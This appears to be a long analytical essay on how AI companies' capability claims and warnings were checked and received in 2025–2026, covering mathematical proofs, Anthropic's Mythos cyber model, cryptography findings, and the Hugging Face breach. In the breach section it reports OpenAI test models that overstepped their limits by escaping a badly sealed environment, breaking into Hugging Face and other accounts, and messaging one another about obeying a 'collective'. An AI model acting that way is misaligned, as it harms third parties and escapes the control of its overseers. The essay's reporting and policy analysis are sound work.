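The conduct people object to in a demonstration can also be evidence for its factual point. Tekofsky cites the spam as something the agents did without human prompting, which made it both annoying and informative. A false demonstration can also expose a real danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that anyone holding a stolen credential could act in an agent's name and plant malicious instructions. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, told Fortune (2026) that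 the site was "a wake-up call in many ways". Leaking 35,000 email addresses was also more serious than sending an unwanted thank-you note.

Although Moltbook's founder, Schlicht, had been ridiculed, Meta confirmed in March 2026 that it had bought the site, and he joined its AI laboratory. According to TechRadar, Meta's reasons had very little to do with conscious bots. Even so, the case gives entrepreneurs little reason to think that overblown publicity is bad for business.

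### What the loudest reactions can't show

The people who complained about AI Village were an unrepresentative group. The agents had chosen them because they were famous programmers, so they had strong opinions about software and large audiences. Recipients who liked the email, or deleted it without a thought, had little reason to write about it. Without knowing how many people received one, no one can work out what share were angry. The complaints also don't show how people in other jobs, such as nurses or electricians, would have felt.

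Moltbook reached many more people, but we don't know whether Schlicht's million visitors were amazed, amused or bored. The well-known reactions came mainly from AI researchers, security companies and technology journalists, who found out within days that much of the story was wrong. Other people may have seen only the screenshots, and some may still believe that AI agents secretly plotted against humanity in January 2026. We can't tell how many from the published commentary.

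## Capability claims and outside checks: mathematics, Mythos and cryptography

Readers of a Moltbook screenshot couldn't tell whether an AI had written it. A mathematical proof is much easier to check because a competent reader can judge it without knowing who or what produced it. Even so, OpenAI's best-known mathematical claim of 2025 was discredited within hours.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed a large number of difficult problems, many of them still unsolved. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that tracks which are open. In October 2025 the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck joked that the company's model GPT-5 had solved one by realising that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim then grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified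 ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that contained solutions. Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival lab Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). OpenAI staff deleted the original post and apologised. Marcus writes in *Erdosgate* that the objections came within hours and Bubeck backtracked the next day.

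Bloom still thought GPT-5's ability to search the literature was impressive enough without exaggeration, and The Decoder reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, saw such searches as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. The word "found" caused the trouble, because GPT-5 had found the papers but most readers thought it had worked out the solutions itself.

### Tests that mathematicians ran themselves

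By February 2026, a group of mathematicians was frustrated enough with companies' unexplained claims to set a test for AI systems. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (2026) describes the project, First Proof, which gave the systems a week to solve ten problems from the organisers' own research. The organisers had not published their solutions, so a model couldn't look them up the way GPT-5 had with the Erdős problems. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and released its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

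Anyone could enter this first round. According to *Nature*, the organisers did not officially verify the results and could not tell whether humans had helped the models. For the second round, they ran the models themselves, with no human help, and 30 mathematicians vetted the answers. Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) released the problems in *First Proof Second Batch*, along with the human solutions, the AI solutions, the referees' reports and the logs. Sceptics could now dispute a referee's judgement of a particular proof, which is more useful than arguing about a deleted post.

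OpenAI became more careful too. In May 2026 it announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Erdős thought the largest possible number grew only slightly faster than *n*, as *n*^(1+ε), where ε shrinks to zero as *n* increases. The model refuted this by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that stays the same however large *n* becomes. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

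This time, outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper explaining it before OpenAI (2026) announced the result. OpenAI had recruited Bloom, its most effective critic, as one of the reviewers, and he could praise the result in his own measured terms. Asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, he gave "a moderated yes". Smithsonian Magazine also contrasts this release with Weil's post of seven months earlier.

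On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that each result came with a proof that a computer can check.

### Navier–Stokes and the argument over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the speed can become infinite, even when the outside force acting on the fluid is smooth.

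OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents. Some tried to prove that fluids always behave well, and others tried to prove the opposite. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding the proof cost millions of dollars, but anyone with the files can check it on a computer.

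OpenAI first described its Navier-Stokes result on a call with reporters, and The Next Web pointed out that it had not yet published the proof. Once the files were public, nobody had to take the company's word for the mathematics, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Humans still had to confirm that the statement in Lean was the one mathematicians cared about, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. That is much less work than reading the 166-page paper, which mathematicians were still digesting, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

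The public argument was mostly about who deserved the credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had worked for months on closely related problems with help from several companies' models. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released a computer-checked proof of a similar result for fluids without viscosity. They used an unusual approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. OpenAI admits it began its own effort after hearing a rumour that it later realised was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

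Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and wanted to know whether the company's models had learned from them. He also alleged that Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name removed because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Buckmaster said that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work and that the proofs differ significantly. But it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster said he didn't know whether that had happened and was not accusing anyone.

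Lean can't show who had the idea, because it checks only whether a proof is valid. The relevant evidence is in OpenAI's training data and internal messages, which outsiders can't inspect. The company offered to show the two mathematicians its prompts, but those wouldn't establish what the model had learned beforehand. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, treats the case as a question of whether scientists can safely use a lab's tools for unpublished work when the lab can also compete with them.

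Better evidence of AI's ability also did little to make mathematicians happier. Tao wrote that a mere rumour about someone's project could now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, and he feared that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas. He was among 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, who signed a letter on 11 September. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their view that the companies' goals and those of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Mathematicians value problems mainly as a way to gain understanding, which takes time.

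Eleven months after complaining that GPT-5 hadn't solved anything, mathematicians were worried because AI was solving so much. They are a tiny and unusual group, but this change fits the hypothesis that anger can rise as AI becomes more capable, even when nobody has broken a promise.

### Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the security company CrowdStrike, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27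 years. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while the company's previous flagship model had produced two.

Many people took this very seriously. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman broke off from writing about a war with Iran to call the decision a "terrifying warning sign". Within six days, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of Wall Street firms to discuss the model.

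Shortly after the launch, Anthropic's Dario Amodei repeated his warning that AI could cause a serious employment crisis. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Altman was a poor judge of the matter, since his company competes with Anthropic. OpenAI also announced that it would keep its own new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public because of the danger. Critics of both companies remembered that OpenAI had said much the same about GPT-2 in 2019.

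### The case against the Mythos announcement

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie, made the most measured criticism. Writing on Schneier on Security, they said they thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but had shown the public "a highlight reel". Their main complaint was that nobody outside the company knew how often Mythos reported flaws that didn't exist. Anthropic said contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. But other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent ones in sound code.

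Suppose a program has 100,000 parts, 100 of which contain a real flaw. A model that catches 90 of those flaws and wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound parts will produce about 1,090 reports, of which only about 8 percent are correct. Its makers could truthfully announce 90 discoveries, but skilled people would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find them.

Schneier and Lie also worried about organisations without early access. Language models do best on software like that in their training data, such as popular browsers, and the organisations with early access mostly make such software. Medical devices and regional banks' systems are less common in the training data and less familiar to Anthropic's engineers, but an attacker who knew one of these fields could supply the missing expertise. They objected to a private company deciding whose systems are protected first. They asked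 for independent audits, the publication of overall performance figures, and funding for academics and civil-society researchers to study the models.

Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, argued that Mythos was nothing new. GPT-4 had exploited 87 percent of the known vulnerabilities in a 2024 test, and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown ones. Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6, which Newport called solid incremental progress. He also cited a test by the security company Aisle in which eight existing models, all cheap and openly available, detected one of the bugs Anthropic had showcased. He concluded that people should disregard almost everything AI companies say about their models until someone else has verified it.

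Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, was the harshest of the three. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, he found only seven pages on cybersecurity in Anthropic's 244-page technical report. The total number of vulnerabilities appeared only in the company's announcements. The report also didn't compare Mythos with the automated bug-finding tools that security teams have used for years, so readers couldn't tell what the model added. No partner had confirmed a specific finding at that point. Anthropic had committed $104 million to Glasswing, but $100 million of that was credit for using Mythos.

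Ottenheimer's best point was about the 181 Firefox attacks. Opus 4.6, not Mythos, had found the flaws they used, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed them. The test also left out some of the browser's main protections. Mythos made 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes, and succeeded in 72.4 percent. But nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, and when Anthropic removed those, the success rate fell to 4.4 percent. The company published this figure itself, but on page 52 of a technical report, where Friedman's readers were unlikely to see it. Even Schneier and Lie, in a sceptical essay, wrongly credited Mythos with finding the flaws.

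Ottenheimer also noted that Mythos had failed to break into a simulated industrial system and had found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. He thought it looked like a tool that succeeds where defences are absent. He saw the more serious danger as political, because a company had given itself the power to classify a technology as too dangerous and to share it with some of the largest firms in the industry.

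### What outsiders found about Mythos

Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla published the first large figure from outside Anthropic. It had fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos found in Firefox, compared with 22 from earlier work with Opus 4.6. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said the team had found no kind of vulnerability that humans can find but the model can't. He thought an elite researcher could find the same bugs, but that each would take months of expensive work.

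Critics then looked at Mozilla's official security notice. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the notice listed 41 entries from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and only three individually credited Anthropic's team. The trade publication SecurityWeek suggested that most of the rest were minor defects or flaws that an attacker couldn't realistically reach. Ottenheimer argued that existing tools already did this kind of work.

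The three credits don't show that Mythos found only three real flaws, because one catalogue entry can cover many bugs and a developer may repair a weakness without giving it an entry. But Mozilla had not published a breakdown by severity, so outsiders could not tell how many of the 271 bugs would have mattered to an attacker. The figure is good evidence that the model finds many real bugs, but weak evidence of how dangerous those bugs were.

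The UK AI Security Institute had independent access to Mythos. In its April evaluation, Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, and it solved 73 percent of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles. The evaluation came up in the comments under flyingpenguin, where a reader accused Ottenheimer of cherry-picking. Ottenheimer replied that Mythos had completed the simulation in only 30 percent of its attempts, and that nobody was defending the network. The institute had also said it couldn't be sure that Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

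By December 2026 that reply was out of date. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models compromised its most difficult simulated network in every completed run. The network was hardened, and its designers had not planted any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test still had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, only eight months passed between the first success on a weakly defended network and consistent success on the institute's hardest one.

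### Which criticisms of Mythos held up

Schneier and Lie's complaint about missing information held up best. Neither Mozilla's total nor the institute's tests show how many false alarms Mythos produces. Schneier and Lie also objected to a single company deciding who gets protection first. That objection has not weakened, and it is stronger if the model is as powerful as Anthropic said, because the decision then matters more.

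Ottenheimer was right that the 181 attacks made Mythos look more versatile than it was, but he went too far in concluding that it offered little new. The previous flagship managed only two working attacks to Mythos's 181, so Mythos was far better at exploiting a flaw once it had one, even if its successes depended on two flaws. His observation that Mythos struggled against good defences was accurate in April, but within a year it was no longer a good guide to how much danger AI posed.

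The claim that small, cheap models could do the same work was weaker. One of Newport's readers pointed out that Aisle had given those models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for. Finding a flaw in a whole operating system is much harder than recognising it in a short extract. Aisle had acknowledged this help and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve alone. Newport had also presented a similar report from the head of the AI company Hugging Face as separate evidence, but the same reader said it described the same experiment, in which case it would not be a second confirmation.

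Newport was right that Mythos continued an existing trend, but wrong to find this reassuring, because the trend was very steep. The rise from 66.6 to 83.1 percent on the benchmark cut the share of tasks that the model fails by about half, and the bug count at Mozilla rose from 22 to 271. Newport's advice to wait for verification is sensible for a columnist, who loses little by waiting a month. It is riskier for someone who runs a hospital's computers, since repairing software early costs far less than a break-in.

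None of this proves what Anthropic intended. The Straits Times reasonably pointed out that, without access to the model, it was hard to judge how much of the warning was scaremongering. Holding back a product is stronger evidence of sincerity than a speech because it means losing sales, but the publicity may have been worth more than those sales. Altman's accusation could therefore be true even though the model's abilities turned out to be real.

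### Cryptography

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography. Lattice cryptography protects messages with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. All the proofs are machine-checked in Lean. A company that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to publish the three reassuring papers.

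The main result is a "quasi-polynomial" quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The term describes how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. An exponential algorithm might need 2^*n* steps, and a quasi-polynomial one *n*^(log *n*). If *n* is 1,024 and the logarithm is to base 2, the first needs 2^1024 steps and the second 2^100. The second number is much smaller but still far beyond any existing computer. These figures aren't estimates for Claude's algorithm, but they show how a result can be a major theoretical advance without putting bank accounts at risk.

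A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, responded almost at once. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) found that the attack doesn't break the main American standards for resisting quantum computers. The group expected the attack to improve, though, and advised everyone to continue moving to those standards. Three days later, the US standards agency said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (NIST, December 2026) that it remained confident in the standards. The Record (December 2026) headlined its report *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

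A second disclosure, on 5 December, was more alarming and much harder to check. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat. Both brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

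Governments had already begun to act. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the country's most sensitive networks to speed up their own move. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by American officials, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The agency too saw no immediate threat. Investors were more nervous, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that one widely used standard in online finance had not been broken.

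Experts had disputed Anthropic's claims about what Mythos could do, but they accepted the mathematics in the lattice papers and discussed its consequences. Public proofs and a quick outside review probably explain much of this difference. The joint statement also made it hard for Altman to accuse Anthropic of fear-based marketing, since his own company had signed it. But better disclosure can't explain the whole difference, because AI had also changed a great deal between April and November. After Navier–Stokes, fewer experts would have doubted that a model had discovered something important in mathematics.

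### Checking a claim without spreading the danger

The announcements differ mainly in how much outsiders could examine.

| Announcement | What outsiders could examine | When an outside check was available |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | The papers GPT-5 had found | Within hours |
| Erdős's 1946 conjecture, May 2026 | The full proof | Before the announcement |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | The proof and its Lean files | As soon as OpenAI posted the files |
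| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected bugs, with access to the model for chosen organisations | Two weeks for Mozilla's total |
| Lattice cryptography, November 2026 | The papers and their Lean proofs | The same day |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, December 2026 | Nothing for the public, though officials received briefings | The same week, from governments |

The claims checked fastest were those for which a single object contained all the necessary evidence, such as the claim that a proof is valid. Whether a model is too dangerous to release depends on how often it fails, how well the world's computers are defended and who would misuse it. No single object could settle all of this, and even the best evidence would leave room for disagreement.

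Restricting access protects the public because a published flaw helps attackers until people install the repair. But it also keeps out researchers who might discover that a company has exaggerated. The protection is also imperfect. Expert Insights describes a Bloomberg report that members of a private online group had gained access to Mythos through an outside contractor on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the group had reached its own systems. Some unauthorised people may therefore have had access to the model while most independent researchers did not.

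Much of what the critics wanted could have been published without helping attackers. They would learn nothing useful from the proportion of Mythos's reports that are false alarms or, once Mozilla had repaired its 271 bugs, from how many of them were serious. The need for secrecy explains why Anthropic withheld details of unrepaired flaws, but not why these figures were missing.

When a lab has good reason to keep details secret, it can show them to an outsider the public has reason to trust. The UK AI Security Institute played this role for Mythos, and could report the model's failures as well as its successes. A company's chosen partners are less convincing, especially if they get free use of the product. A lab can also publish a digital fingerprint of a secret document, which reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone confirm later that the lab hasn't changed them. This would prove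 that a discovery existed when the fingerprint was published, but not that it was correct.

Researchers can usually publish the details of a software flaw once most people have installed the repair. But replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government networks takes years, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found may have to stay secret for much of that time. Until then, the public has to rely on the word of two companies that sell AI and of government agencies, some of which also spy. People who trust neither have little evidence beyond how these organizations act, and both companies are hurrying to replace their own encryption.

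## The Hugging Face breach and the September 2026 warnings

A warning shot is an event that causes limited harm and shows that a larger danger is possible. People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether one would change policy. Optimists think politicians respond much more readily to events than to forecasts, as they have after plane crashes and reactor accidents. Pessimists think people can explain away any single event, and point out that covid-19 killed millions but led to far less preparation for the next pandemic than experts had asked for. Buck Shlegeris took the pessimistic view in 2024, doubting that a developer would slow down after catching its own AI trying to escape. A warning shot could also produce a hasty law aimed at the wrong danger.

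In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The breach is about as close as AI has come to a warning shot, since it hurt nobody and did little financial damage.

### Who disclosed the breach first

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI agent system for the whole intrusion but said the company didn't know which model the attacker had used. Hugging Face had already called in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. The attacker was still unknown on 20 July, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the story. OpenAI (2026) first commented on 21 July, when it admitted that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test.

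This order of events rules out the simplest publicity theory, that OpenAI made up the break-in, because Hugging Face had already found it, investigated it and reported it to the police. Hugging Face also had no reason to make OpenAI's models look impressive, since it didn't know whose models they were.

Hugging Face did have an interest of its own, because it promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the attack gave it a good argument for them. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, thought this was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.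 Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wrote in a statement for OpenAI's announcement that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

The order of disclosure is weaker evidence that OpenAI was being candid, because Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and OpenAI may have expected investigators to trace the attack eventually. A company in that position does better by confessing first. OpenAI also chose flattering words. It wrote in its headline that the two companies would "partner to address security incident", and in the text it described an unprecedented event "involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Although the break-in was real, critics could reasonably call the presentation publicity.

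### Public relations or negligence

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times (*‘Primarily a PR story’*) that the Hugging Face breach was "primarily a public-relations story promoted by OpenAI". He saw it as part of a campaign that began with GPT-2's announcement in 2019. In his view, OpenAI openly calls its technology dangerous to imply that it is powerful and deserves large investments and a privileged regulatory status. He didn't deny that the models had broken in. He said language models were getting quite good at finding security flaws, and he expected this to make computer systems safer as long as defenders had comparable models.

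The newspaper's technology editor, Vishal Mathur, added that no one really cared about the breach on 16 July and that it took OpenAI's "spin" to get attention. But a more mundane explanation is that a break-in by an unknown hacker's AI mainly interests security specialists, whereas a leading lab losing control of its own models interests everyone, however plainly the lab reports it.

Security specialists also disliked the announcement, but several were more concerned about negligence. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins, a well-known hacker and security expert, called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He thought the headlines had missed the real story, that OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards, run them in a badly sealed environment and failed to watch them closely enough to stop them. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher,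 objected to saying that the model "went rogue" because the phrase shifts blame from the people who ran the experiment to the software.

*OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University as saying that it "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". He seems to have been referring to four accounts on other services that the models also got into, whose login details were publicly exposed. His description fits those accounts better than it fits Hugging Face.

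If the breach was mostly a publicity exercise, the public can safely pay less attention to it, but if OpenAI was reckless, people have more reason to worry and the case for outside rules is stronger. Hutchins complained of both publicity-seeking and recklessness in one interview. Counting hostile comments would therefore be a poor way to find out how many people thought the danger was unreal.

OpenAI did more in response than Shlegeris might have expected. Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also shut down the unreleased prototype involved. It asked two outside organisations, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research (which Shlegeris runs), to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. But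 any slowdown was short, as OpenAI released its next model, Astra, on 3 September, about six weeks after its confession.

### The employees' letter and the first bills

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026), including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each participant gains by not doing so.

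thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, passes on a count from the first evening, which used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce. It found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Those workforces presumably include many salespeople and office staff, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. However, signing was not much of a costly signal. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, so an OpenAI employee who signed it was hardly defying the boss.

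Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 23 July that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. They had probably drafted most of it before OpenAI's admission two days earlier. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their own models had also got into other organisations' systems. On 10 August, Sanders (2026), the independent senator from Vermont, wrote to the heads of all three companies. He quoted each company's promises to stop development if its safeguards fell behind, and told them to keep those promises or expect the Senate to act.

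On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

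The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another, such as "We should obey collective". Newport had explained lines like this as ordinary language-model output. He may be right, but Sanders still found them alarming enough to include.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

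Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in seven posts on X. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he said executives "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said many senior people express their fears in private but tone them down for the press. He called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" that might make American labs more willing to agree to slow down.

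Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This admission is more informative than his percentage because it concerns work he runs, while the percentage is a personal guess about the future of the whole world.

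The shares Coxon gave up are better evidence against a marketing stunt than his denial, which a marketer would also make. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. They were probably worth a lot, because the company was about to go public. He still held OpenAI shares, but calling OpenAI irresponsible was unlikely to raise their price. Coxon also said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals, so his account is evidence of what his colleagues believed rather than of any particular misconduct.

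Axios reported that he drew 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the figure at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which implies about 6 million for Leike's posts. Views count how often a post appeared on a screen, so one person can account for several, and someone who disliked the post and scrolled past counts as much as someone who agreed with it.

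Hostile commentary had already begun by 10 September, when *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) raised questions about Coxon on the conservative site Townhall. The most damaging story came from Pirate Wires, a publication about Silicon Valley. According to a summary in Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY., had worked with Coxon on media appearances and had tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when the Fox News host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign.

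If the report is accurate, Coxon at least left out something viewers would have wanted to know. This matters because his post asked people to trust his account of private conversations they couldn't check. But sincere people also hire publicists, and Pirate Wires didn't dispute what he said about AI. The PR firm's other clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to cause human extinction, and Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of people who make such predictions. Its involvement is therefore weak evidence of a plot by either camp.

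### From the resignation to the White House accord

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce a shutdown bill |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
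| 10 August | Sanders tells three companies to pause |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill |
| 8–9 September | Coxon resigns and Hubinger supports his warning |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown |
| 22 September | President Trump promises to encourage superintelligence |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil the bill |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a safety accord |
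| 30 November | OpenAI's leaders propose limits on AI's abilities |
| 4 December | Anthropic responds to the proposal |

Politicians responded to Coxon within a day. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that AI needed guardrails.

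*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay that Saturday. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

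Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Both suspicions find some support in Amodei's own statement that a coordinated slowdown needn't sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That doesn't make the plan a bad one, but it means he could have proposed it either sincerely or cynically.

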